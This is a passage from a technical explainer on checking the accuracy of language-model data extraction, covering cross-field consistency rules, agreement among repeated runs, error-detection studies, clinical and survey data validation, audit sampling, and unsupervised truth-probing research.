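A program can also vote on each field separately and assemble a record from the winners. This can create a contradiction that none of the runs contained:

| | Subtotal | Tax | Total |
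|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| Run 2 | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Run 3 | 220 | 20 | 240 |
| Majority | 200 | 20 | 240 |

Each run adds up, but the majority record doesn't. A developer who votes by field should therefore check the rules again after the vote.

### The distance between two records

Requiring two whole records to be identical is usually too strict. If each of 20 fields independently matches in 97% of pairs of runs, all 20 match in only 54%. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, therefore measure how similar two records are. STED, short for semantic tree edit distance, treats a record as a tree whose branches are the fields and measures how much editing it takes to change one tree into the other.

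At each level, STED pairs up the fields in the cheapest way, so their order doesn't matter. It recognizes `user_name` and `userName` as the same field, compares text by meaning, and requires numbers to match exactly. With $d$ for the total cost of the pairing, $u$ for the difference in the number of fields and $m$ for the larger number of fields, the similarity is

$$1-\min\left(1,\ \frac{d+0.1\,u}{m}\right)$$

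Suppose one run returns a subtotal of 200, a tax of 20 and a total of 220, and a second returns the same fields in another order but with a total of 202. If names and values count equally, a field with a matching name and a different number counts as half a mismatch. The similarity is then 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. In a flat record with 40 fields, the same misread total would give a similarity of 0.99.

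This dilution probably helps explain why the average similarity was still 0.954 when the researchers changed the meaning of values in their test records, only slightly below the 0.981 for harmless rewordings. *Object Aligner* (2026) points out that STED has no settings for individual fields and returns a single number. A reviewer would need a field-by-field comparison to know which fields to check.

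The formula that combines many comparisons into one score has a stranger problem. It uses the spread of the similarities instead of their level:

$$\text{score}=\left(\frac{1}{1+2\hat\sigma}\right)^{20}$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the similarities divided by its largest possible value. If three runs are identical except for totals of 220, 202 and 2,200, every pair is equally similar, so the standard deviation is zero and the score is a perfect 1 even though the totals disagree. The paper also gives a plain average of the similarities, which doesn't have this flaw.

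Wang and colleagues used the method to rank six models from 2024 and early 2025, running 75 prompts ten times at each of nine temperatures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.999 for consistent structure but only 0.495 for consistent content. Low content scores don't necessarily mean errors here, because some prompts asked for a quiz, and two different quizzes can both be good.

### How well agreement finds extraction errors

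The usual measure of an error detector is AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong value as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

In Jin and colleagues' tests on invoices and advertising forms, agreement among five runs had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.73. The confidence that the model stated in a single run did about as well, with a fifth as many runs. The researchers also calculated what share of values a company could accept without review while keeping the error rate among them at or below 10%. On real invoices, a company using agreement could accept 0.2% of one model's values and none of the other's. They argue that this was mainly because the models often returned the same wrong value every time.

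Kumar (2026) got a similar result in *Beyond Logprobs* with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on invoices from the same public collection. He also tried two ways of reading each document. One prompt asks for the value of a specific field, which pushes the model to supply something even if the field is missing. The other asks the model to scan the whole document and list the values it finds, so the model tends to overlook values that don't stand out.

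| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.744 |
| Trained program, agreement between the two readings only | 0.828 |
| Trained program, all signals except the second reading | 0.911 |
| Trained program, all signals | 0.928 |

The other signals include image quality and the OCR software's confidence. The programs in the last three rows had an advantage because they learned from 1,072 labeled values, while the first three signals used no labels. With only 267 test values, small differences are also weak evidence. Still, it makes sense that comparing two readings with different weaknesses would reveal errors that five similar readings repeat.

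### Judging one output several times

CONSTRUCT instead keeps a single output and has a language model judge it five times, with a different prompt each time. Goh and Mueller (2026) describe and test the method in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*. Both work for Cleanlab, which sells this kind of scoring to businesses.

Each field's score is the average of the values from four of the five calls. One call rates every field from 0 to 100, and another chooses from five verbal ratings between "certain" and "likely incorrect". The other two each list the fields that look wrong, which gives a listed field 0.1 and an unlisted one 0.9. If an invoice total gets 20 out of 100 and "uncertain" (0.25), and only one of the last two calls lists it, its score is (0.2 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 4, or about 0.36.

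To score the whole record, CONSTRUCT takes the harmonic mean of the field scores from each of the first two calls, then averages these two means with the overall scores from the other three calls. The harmonic mean makes one low field score count heavily. If five fields score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.80, but the harmonic mean is 0.24.

Goh and Mueller tested outputs from three Google models (Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini) on four datasets. This table gives the best result that any of the five models achieved:

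| Dataset | Fields right | Records entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, dates and amounts in financial text | 94.9% | 70.0% |
| Personal information, 56 categories | 97.9% | 46.0% |
| Insurance claims | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Facts about a data table, such as its number of rows | 96.4% | 77.0% |

CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC for whole records on every dataset and for every model. Token probabilities worked well for some models and badly for others, and OpenAI and Google didn't reveal them for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A single model judge did moderately well. For individual fields, a separate judge for each field beat one judge that rated them all, but CONSTRUCT beat both. Cleanlab's article on the same tests, *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* (2025), reports a 25% advantage for CONSTRUCT in precision and recall. Cleanlab built the method, the benchmark and the comparison,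 so an independent test would be valuable. The comparison also leaves out agreement among repeated extractions, so it doesn't show which of the two ways to use five calls is better.

In the test, GPT-4.1 mini described a column called "Identifier" as text but also gave it a maximum value, although the instructions said to leave the maximum of a text column empty. CONSTRUCT gave that field a score of 0.05, but a cross-field rule would also have caught the error, without any further model calls. In one of the insurance claims, the model invented an insured object for a customer who had slipped in a shop. CONSTRUCT gave that field 0.25, and no cross-field rule would have caught the error.

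### Errors in the answer keys

Goh and Mueller made their own benchmark because every public one they examined had many wrong or inconsistent answers. They don't say how common these errors are, but their examples are convincing. One answer key lists the date of an examination as a person's date of birth. Another classifies Louisiana as a political entity in one text and Texas as a location in the next.

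A third example is a contradiction in the source document. A lease gives its term as five years, "from January 1, 2009 to December 31, 2014", which is six years. A registration certificate in the same document gives the end date as December 31, 2013, which makes five. The answer key uses the 2014 date. A model that worked out the correct date would lose a point, and a detector that accepted the model's answer would seem to have missed an error. A rule that checks the term against the two dates would flag the answer key's values.

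### Errors that repeat

Comparing repeated outputs can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They compare the model's answer at temperature 0 with 15 random samples at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples have the same meaning as the answer, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

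They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors on science and trivia questions, using Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of their errors.

The researchers then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The ranges below cover all four models and both sets of questions.

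| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes on this model and a second one | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy often does worse than guessing on self-consistent errors. This almost follows from the definition of these errors, because they barely vary between outputs, while right answers sometimes vary a little and so score as more likely to be wrong. The drop in the other detectors' performance is more informative, since the definition doesn't involve probabilities or activations.

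The researchers had a second model read the first model's answer and trained another probe on the second model's activations. This recovered roughly half of the performance that the first probe had lost. A larger second model helped most. On one set of errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825, a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.874, and the two together reached 0.879. Most of the gain therefore came from using the stronger model rather than from combining the two probes. The method needs labeled answers for training and access to the models' internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer.

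### Repetition in current models

The models in that study are old and small, but current ones also repeat their failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with different details. Each model tried every question six times. From these tries the researchers calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each.

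| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 | After one failure, the next three also fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 52% |

The last column is the published chance that all four tries at a question fail, divided by the chance that one try fails. When GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, gets a question wrong, it almost always gets it wrong again. Its wrong answers may differ, so comparing them could still expose some of these failures. The questions aren't extraction tasks, and the researchers kept only those that some model had already failed.

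Models that failed on a question often succeeded when its details were changed. For the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure, only one question produced failures, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries. This suggests that a team should vary the input between runs, for instance by cropping the page differently or asking for the fields in another order, rather than send the same request five times. It is only a suggestion, because the four questions in a group can have different answers, so their answers can't be checked against each other like two readings of the same invoice.

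### Comparing different models

Another way to break the repetition is to ask a different model. Finch-Zk does this for ordinary text. Several models answer differently worded versions of the same prompt, and a judge model compares the first answer with the others piece by piece. Another model then rewrites the pieces that seem wrong. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) reports that Finch-Zk raised the F1 score for detecting errors by 6% to 39% over existing methods on one dataset. On a set of hard science questions, its corrections raised accuracy by up to 9 percentage points.

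How much a second model helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Other studies found much more overlap in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models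 tend to share more of their errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

The 9.6% and the 87% are compatible because they cover different cases. The 9.6% is a share of all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions the second model got right. The 87% covers only cases where the models were already wrong and had few wrong options to choose from. If a stronger model correctly answers most of the questions a weaker one gets wrong, the overlap is small even if they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. A second model of equal ability is a less promising check than a stronger one.

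When the input is a document, models can also share errors that come from text extraction. If the OCR software turns 220 into 202, every model that works from its text will return 202.

Shared errors can also enter a detector through its training labels. Chao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Deep Dive*, extract tables from text and train probes to find wrong values. After corrections, some made by people, the share of wrong rows fell from as much as 30% to below 1%. The training labels can come from people or from the consensus of several stronger models. If those models all made the same mistake, a wrong value would be labeled correct and the probe would be trained on that label.

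### When the two signals differ

On the furniture invoice, the two checks gave opposite results for a wrong total and a wrong description. They can also both catch an error or both miss it:

| What five runs return | Do the runs agree? | Do the records satisfy the rules? | Which check catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A total of 202 every time, because of an OCR error | Yes | No | Rules |
| "desk lamp" three times, "desk clamp" twice | No | Yes | Comparison |
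| A total of 220 three times, 202 twice | No | Not the two with 202 | Both |
| Sender and recipient swapped every time | Yes | Yes | Neither |

Rules are most useful in the first row, because agreement makes the wrong total look reliable. In the third row, the rules also help choose between the versions. A vote would pick 220 here, but if three runs had returned 202, it would pick the wrong total and the equations would still favor 220.

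None of the studies described here measures how many more errors a team would catch by using both checks. Jin and colleagues come closest. Their trained program combines arithmetic rules with agreement between two models, but they don't report its AUROC without the rules. The inputs they describe also don't include agreement among the five runs. In their receipt study, Hemmer and colleagues ran one model up to 16 times, but only to find an output that passed the rules.

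Without such a study, the gain from using both checks is known only within wide limits. Suppose the rules catch 45% of the wrong records and disagreement between repeated outputs catches 50%. Together they catch 50% if disagreement catches everything the rules do, 72.5% if the two checks are statistically independent, and 95% if they never catch the same record. False alarms combine in the same way, because a correct record is flagged if either check flags it. To measure the gain for its own system, a team would have to run both checks on a labeled sample and count the wrong records that only one of them flags.

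## Consistency checks in working data systems

Organizations that check large numbers of real records seldom have the correct values for more than a few hundred of them. They know how many records their rules flag, and sometimes how many flags lead to a correction, but rarely how many errors the rules miss. Statistical offices and companies that extract cancer data from health records have published the most about this.

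### Flatiron Health's VALID framework

Flatiron Health, an affiliate of the drug company Roche, supplies researchers with data from cancer patients' records. Details such as when a cancer spread often appear only in doctors' notes. Trained readers called abstractors enter these details into structured fields, and language models now do some of this work.

The company checks the models' output with a framework called VALID, which Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025) set out in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*. A journal version (2026) followed. It has three parts:

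- Comparison with abstractors: two people independently read the same few hundred patients' notes, which gives both a reference for the model and a measure of how well people do.
- Verification checks: a program looks for contradictions and implausible values. This part needs no answer key.
- Replication: researchers repeat an analysis whose result they already know, such as how long a group of patients survived, and see if the extracted data give the same result.

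*Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, by Flatiron oncologist Cohen (2025), explains why one kind of check isn't enough. A model can score well on every field while dates that are a few days off put events in the wrong order. Data without obvious contradictions can still give a wrong answer about a particular drug or group of patients.

Some consistency checks are hard rules. The Tuva Project's *Test Catalog*, a public list of checks for health data, includes one for appointments that end before they start. Most clinical checks are soft. Pharmacy Times' *Q&A* with a data quality director describes checking whether the recorded stages of a cancer agree and whether the treatment fits the patient's condition. Clinical Research News' *Making the (Regulatory) Grade With Real-World Data* (2020) gives another example: a scan showing a growing cancer should lead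 to a change of treatment or a referral to hospice.

### Results for prostate cancer

In Ward, Qian and colleagues' *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer...* (2026), Flatiron staff applied VALID to 373,524 US patients. The model's F1 score was below the abstractors' by 2.10% for the first diagnosis and its date, 2.11% for the spread of the cancer and its date, and 0.52% for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment.

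The verification check counted patients who had more than one line of therapy (a planned course of treatment) while their cancer had spread but still responded to hormone treatment. A second line at that stage may be an error, because a cancer that grows during hormone treatment is usually reclassified as resistant, though a patient may also switch drugs because of side effects. The share of such patients was 3.3% higher in the model's data than in a dataset from abstractors. Hankinson (2026), in *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research*, interprets this as percentage points. Neither account includes the two shares.

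*Extending the Validation of Accuracy for Large Language Model...* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK application, which covers 13,901 patients. The model's F1 scores were within 2.6 points of the abstractors' for the date of first diagnosis and within 2.3 points for the date of spread. A date up to 30 days off counted as correct, and an error that large can put a treatment before the diagnosis it was for.

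The UK check concerned surgery to remove the prostate, which is rare when the cancer has already spread at diagnosis. The model recorded it for 0.3% of those patients, compared with 15.2% of patients whose cancer spread later. If the 0.3% all belong in the second group, and misclassified patients have had surgery as often as the rest of that group, then about 2% of the first group are misclassified (0.3 ÷ 15.2). But a note that mentions surgery probably also helps the model put the patient in the right group. Misclassified patients would then have had surgery less often than the rest of their group, so this check would miss more of them and 2% would be too low.

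Both teams also replicated known results:

| Measure | Model's data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US: median survival, hormone-blocking drugs | 25.3 months | 24.4 (abstractors) |
| US: median survival, PARP inhibitors | 15.8 months | 15.9 (abstractors) |
| UK: median survival, hormone-blocking drugs | 44.8 months | 42.3 (abstractors) |
| UK: median survival, taxane chemotherapy | 37.1 months | 37.0 (abstractors) |
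| UK: alive after one year, stage IV | 85.4% | 84.3% (national registry) |
| UK: already spread at diagnosis, 2021 | 18.6% | 16.4% (national registry) |
| UK: prostate removed, 2021 | 15.6% | 14.6% (national registry) |

The last row would reveal an error that the surgery check could miss. A model that overlooked most operations could pass that check because it would find very few among patients whose cancer had already spread, but its overall surgery rate would be far below the registry's. The survival figures are weaker evidence about individual records, because dates that are too early and too late can cancel out in a median.

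Both applications were written entirely by Flatiron employees, so the company is assessing its own product. Hankinson calls the US survival results "clinically interchangeable" with the abstractors'. Each application reports only one verification check, and neither gives a failure rate for a hard rule such as dates out of order. An independent team would need those rates and the records that failed to judge how well the checks work.

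### When human data fail the same checks

A model's failure rate is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. Suppose 8% of the model's records break a soft rule, and 5% of the abstractors' records for the same patients do. The two must differ on at least 3% of the patients, and where they differ, at least one is wrong. If the abstractors made no mistakes, the model would be wrong on at least 3%. It could be wrong on many more, because errors that hide real exceptions would offset errors that create false ones.

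If the two datasets cover different patients, even this minimum no longer holds. The US comparison has this problem because the abstractors' dataset was separate. The 3.3% difference could come from the model, the abstractors or the patients.

Data from human abstractors often fail checks. Ontada, another cancer data company, tested two kinds of checks on 272 human-abstracted charts (Rembert, Spillson and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing Oncology Real World Data Quality Through Clinically Relevant Edit Checks*). Standard checks, for missing values and dates out of order, produced 502 items to examine and 65 queries. Clinical checks, for example on whether a mutation was correctly recorded as positive or negative, produced 616 items and 249 queries. The reported correction rates, 13% and 40%, equal the queries divided by the items, so apparently each query led to a correction.

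The clinical rules took more expertise to write, but a larger share of their flags led to errors that needed fixing. A model with the same failure rate as these abstractors would not necessarily be accurate, since the abstractors' own records contained hundreds of errors.

### Hit rates in business surveys

Statistical offices call their data-checking rules "edits", and the hit rate is the share of flags that lead to a correction. Statistics Canada's *Quality Guidelines* describe hit rates for soft edits as poor, "often as low as 20-30%".

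*A Generic Tool To Assess Impact Of Changing Edit Rules*, by Silva, Bucknall and colleagues, reports how consistency checks performed in Britain's Annual Business Inquiry. In 2005, 1,712 catering businesses returned a short questionnaire, and the statistics office checked the responses against 18 rules, only one of them hard. The rules flagged 606 questionnaires (35.4%). Staff changed 32.2% of the flagged fields and left the rest as they were. Across seven sectors, the rules flagged 45% of the short questionnaires, with rates from 23% in service trades to 82% in retail.

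A hit rate for fields is usually lower than flag precision, which counts records. Silva and colleagues give the example of a business that reports a turnover of 120 and total costs of 150, made up of 140 in employment costs and 10 in other costs. The costs add up, but they break a rule that turnover must exceed total costs. Staff then correct employment costs to 100 and total costs to 110. The rule flagged turnover, whose value was correct, and total costs, whose value was wrong, so the field hit rate is 50% even though the record did contain an error. The rule did not flag employment costs, which were also wrong.

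The hit rate also counts every change as a correction. Statistics Canada warns that staff may change values just to make the data pass the checks, and that at some point editing introduces as many errors as it removes.

### Over-editing and selective editing

According to Statistics Canada's guidelines, editing is probably the most expensive part of a survey, and much of it makes almost no difference to the published totals. Statistics Canada calls this over-editing. Software makes it tempting because rules are easy to add, but someone then has to investigate what they flag.

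Often a few large errors account for most of the change that editing makes to an estimate. Selective editing therefore ranks records by how much an error in them could matter. Thompson and Hostetter (2001), in *Investigation of Selective Editing Procedures Using Quinquennial Data*, tried this at the US Census Bureau, sending analysts only the questionnaires likely to affect the published tables. A simple score for record $i$ is

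$$\text{score}_i = \frac{w_i\,|z_i - \hat z_i|}{\hat T}$$

Here $z_i$ is the reported value, $\hat z_i$ is the value the office expected (for instance, last year's value), $w_i$ is the number of businesses the record represents, and $\hat T$ is the estimated total. Suppose the total is £2 billion. A café that represents 20 businesses reports £300,000 instead of the expected £100,000, so an error there could shift the total by £4 million, or 0.2%. A restaurant chain that represents only itself reports £90 million instead of £60 million, so an error there could shift the total by 1.5%. The analyst calls the chain first, although the café's figure is further from its expected value in percentage terms.

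Selective editing can save a lot of work. In 1992 Latouche and Berthelot reported that a Canadian retail survey lost almost no accuracy when staff recontacted only a third of the businesses with suspicious responses. In 2005 the British office stopped applying the edits to businesses with a turnover below £250,000. This cut flagged records on the short catering questionnaire by 45.7%, but Silva and colleagues cite an internal study showing that leaving small businesses' errors uncorrected could substantially harm the estimates.

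The method suits a company that needs total spending from its invoices. It suits a hospital less well if doctors use each record to treat a patient, because an error that doesn't change any average can still harm that patient.

### Human errors and model errors

Survey hit rates don't carry over directly to language models, because people and models make different mistakes. Businesses report pounds on a form that asks for thousands of pounds often enough that the British office corrects this error automatically before applying the other edits. People also forget, or keep their accounts in categories that don't match the form. *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments* found more implausible heights than weights in hospital records, probably because staff enter height in several fields, as an estimate, a patient's report or a measurement.

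A model is more likely to take a real value from the wrong place or invent support for an answer. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) used a model to fill in 53 fields from each of 24,588 summaries of sarcoma cases. The most common validation failure (60.9%) was a supporting quotation that did not appear in the summary. *Dementia-R1* (2026) reports that its model attributed some test results to the wrong date.

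Each business fills in its own survey form, so one owner's misunderstanding usually affects one return. A single model may process every record, and if it reads the printing date as the invoice date in a particular layout, the error affects all documents with that layout. Survey edits also have trouble with repeated errors. Statistics Canada points out that they can't detect small errors that a business makes the same way every year, and that tightening the rules doesn't help. A model's record is easier to check than a survey answer in one respect, because the reviewer can reread the document instead of relying on someone's memory.

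### Workload and drift

Failure rates help plan reviewers' work. *Development and Validation of ML-DQA* (2022) used 2,999 checks on data about 247,536 patients in five hospital machine-learning projects, and clinicians reviewed the results. In a larger system, described in *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026) used a model to search 919,783 notes for substance use disorders. Simple phrase rules and a comparison with the notes removed 14.59% of the diagnoses the model reported. The team made the rules strict because adding a false diagnosis to a patient's record seemed worse than missing one that the billing codes might already contain.

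A sudden change in the failure rate can also reveal that the documents or the model have changed, but a steady rate does not rule out such a change. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, ran GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4 nano, on the same 1,500 hospital discharge summaries. The two models gave different main reasons for admission on close to half of the summaries, while rewording the prompt changed the main reason on about one in eight. The only cross-field rule for this field required the main reason to appear in the record's list of reasons, so both models' answers could pass even when they differed. A team that switches models should therefore run both on the same sample and compare the values as well as the failure rates.

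### Auditing the unflagged records

None of these counts measures flag recall, because reviewers seldom look at unflagged records. The British survey tool treats a record as correct if it breaks no rule, and it counts an error as missed only if the old rules caught it and the relaxed rules don't. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of error-free final data often doesn't hold.

Epidemiologists call the distortion from verifying only some records "partial verification bias." Labeling a random sample of the unflagged records, as in the earlier photograph example, avoids it. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) uses simulated health data to compare this kind of sampling with verification that depends on the outcome.

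Suppose a team has 20,000 extracted records. Its rules flag 400, and reviewers find that 320 of those are wrong. To learn how many of the 19,600 unflagged records are wrong, it needs a random sample of size

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,q(1-q)}{m^2}$$

where $q$ is the share it expects to be wrong, $m$ is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If the team expects 3% and wants a margin of one percentage point, it needs 1,118 records. At five minutes each, that is about 93 hours of work.

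Suppose the reviewers find 34 wrong records in the sample, or 3.0%. That implies about 596 wrong records among the 19,600, so

$$\text{flag recall} \approx \frac{320}{320 + 596} \approx 35\%$$

The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong records is about 2.2% to 4.2%, which puts recall between 28% and 43%.

A smaller audit may be too imprecise. IOMED, a company that extracts hospital data, sets a margin of error of five percentage points in its *AI Model and Data Verification Methodology*. In the example, that margin is too wide to distinguish a 1% error rate among unflagged records (62% recall) from a 5% rate (25% recall). Even finding no errors in a sample of 300 unflagged records would show only that their error rate is probably below 1%, which allows up to 196 missed errors.

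Two medical projects did audit random samples. For *Dementia-R1*, a clinician checked 600 notes and found 11 errors (1.8%). In the sarcoma project, validation failed for 0.5% of all fields. An audit of every field in 100 random summaries then found 57 mismatches with the reference answers, about 1.1% of all fields and 5.1% of those where the model or the reference had an answer. The researchers calculated the confidence interval by resampling whole summaries, because errors in the same document often occur together, so 53 fields from one summary carry less information than 53 fields from different summaries.

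Random auditing also works alongside selective editing. *Probability-Sampling Approach to Editing* proposes reviewing the highest-scoring records and a random sample of the rest, then using the errors in that sample to correct the estimated total. A team with extracted records can likewise review every flag and audit a random sample of the unflagged records each month. At 100 audits a month, it would take about a year to reach the 1,118 in the example, and the team would have to restart the count if the model changed during that time.

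## Why outputs that satisfy every rule can still be wrong

The errors that an audit finds in unflagged records are coherent. Many begin with one mistake about what the record describes. Suppose a scanned file holds discharge letters for two patients, and the model fills in one patient's record from the other's letter. The diagnosis and treatment dates are consistent because they belong to the same person. To detect the mix-up, a program has to compare the record with something outside it, such as the patient number the hospital expected. The same problem occurs when a model reads the wrong invoice in a bundle.

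*Right Values, Wrong Places*, the study in which models rearranged known records into a hierarchy, shows how strongly fields stay together in such mix-ups. In four test conditions, 6,293 records moved whole to a wrong place, compared with about 0.06 expected if each field had been misplaced independently. When a record was missing from the output altogether, another whole record was often in its place (91% of the time for one model and 49% for another). Telling the models to check each record's position before answering did not change the pattern, but removing the causes worked. When the researchers sorted the input into the order of the output and had the models write each record's full position beside it, three models got every new synthetic task right. The models were given all the correct values, so the study doesn't show how often such mix-ups happen when a model reads documents.

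### Four smaller causes

A model can calculate a field instead of reading it. If it misreads a subtotal of 200 as 290 and calculates the other fields from that, it writes a tax of 29 and a total of 319. All the equations hold because the model used them to produce the numbers.

A blank field can hide an error in another field. Suppose a model misreads a birth year of 1931 as 1951. If it also extracts the year of death, 1949, the record contradicts itself. If it leaves the year of death blank, a rule that compares the two years can't catch the error. *ExtractBench* (2026) notes that a model that struggles with part of a schema can skip fields or return empty values. Making every field compulsory is a poor solution, because a model may then invent a value that the document doesn't contain. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* instead separates values that the source calls unknown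 from values that the source never mentions. If the schema includes that distinction, a reviewer can at least ask why a field is blank.

Some fields appear in no rule. An invoice number with two digits swapped is wrong, but nothing else on the invoice depends on it.

Errors can also cancel. If the model swaps two prices and writes 140 for the desk lamp and 60 for the office chair, the sum is still 200. Swaps within a column never change its total, and they are a natural mistake for a model that matches values to the wrong rows. Two random misreadings rarely cancel, because one has to be too high by exactly as much as the other is too low.

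### Why fields written in order tend to agree

Because a language model uses earlier fields as context for later ones, the probability of a record with fields $y_1$ to $y_n$, given a document $x$, is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model assigns a dim photograph of a kitchen a 70% probability of being a kitchen and 30% of being a patio, and its output has one field for the place and another for whether it is indoors. If the model filled in each field independently, choosing at random with those probabilities, 42% of its records would contradict themselves and 9% would have both fields wrong but consistent with each other. A rule that checks whether the fields agree would flag 42 of every 51 wrong records and miss the other 9.

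Now suppose the model writes the place first. Patios are outdoors in the text that models learn from, so once the model has written "patio" it will almost certainly write "outdoors". Each field is still wrong 30% of the time, but the errors now fall in the same records. This raises the share of records that are entirely right from 49% to 70%, but the rule flags none of the wrong ones.

A developer who wants to keep the check can ask for the redundant field in a separate request, so that the first answer isn't in the model's context. This requires another call, and it doesn't help if the model misreads the photograph in the same way both times.

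### Why consistency can't single out the truth

A cross-field rule takes only the record as input. If a model returns the same record for two different documents, the rules give the same result both times, even if the record is right for only one of them. Adding rules reduces the number of wrong records that pass, but it cannot exclude a record that would be correct for a different document.

Researchers have tested a more ambitious version of the idea, which is that truth might be the only thing inside a language model that is consistent in the right way. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model knows without using its answers or any labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's internal activations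 for both. They then trained a probe to give each text a probability of being true. Writing $p^+$ for the probability of the "yes" text and $p^-$ for the "no" text, the probe minimizes the average of

$$\bigl[p^+-(1-p^-)\bigr]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement would meet this condition, so the second term penalizes the probe unless one of the two probabilities is near zero.

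The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one answer. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Adding wrong answers to the prompt lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. This may be evidence that consistency found something closer to knowledge than the model's output, but the method doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". In the tests, Burns and colleagues used the labels to pick the side with the higher accuracy.

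### The proof that any feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the condition doesn't pick out truth at all. The argument takes four steps:

1. Choose any yes-or-no property of the questions, for instance whether the question mentions an animal.
2. Let the probe set $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ for every question that has the property, and $p^+=0$ and $p^-=1$ for every other question.
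3. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the first term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero too.
4. The probe therefore has the best possible score, although it answers yes to "Are cats reptiles?"

With 1,000 yes-or-no questions, there are $2^{1000}$ possible sets of answers, and each gets a perfect score. A second theorem shows that for any probe, whether or not its score is perfect, and any set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and gets the same score.

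The theorems show that such probes exist but don't show that training will find them. A real probe is a simple function of the activations and can't express every property. So Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment in which they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and looked for the direction that should separate positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. In many training runs, the probe had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

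In another test, each prompt included the opinion of an invented expert called Alice, and the probe predicted her opinion rather than the review's. The researchers acknowledge that it may have tracked something even simpler, such as whether the word "positive" appeared twice.

The consistency condition may not be why the original method worked. A standard statistical technique that ignores consistency and finds the direction of greatest variation gave similar answers. This suggests that the probe finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which is sometimes truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to remove the influence of other prominent features, but this did not solve the problem in later tests.

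Cross-field rules are often stricter than the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter conditions to have the same problem, because a model can also represent another person's beliefs, which may be fully consistent.

### Labeling data by coherence

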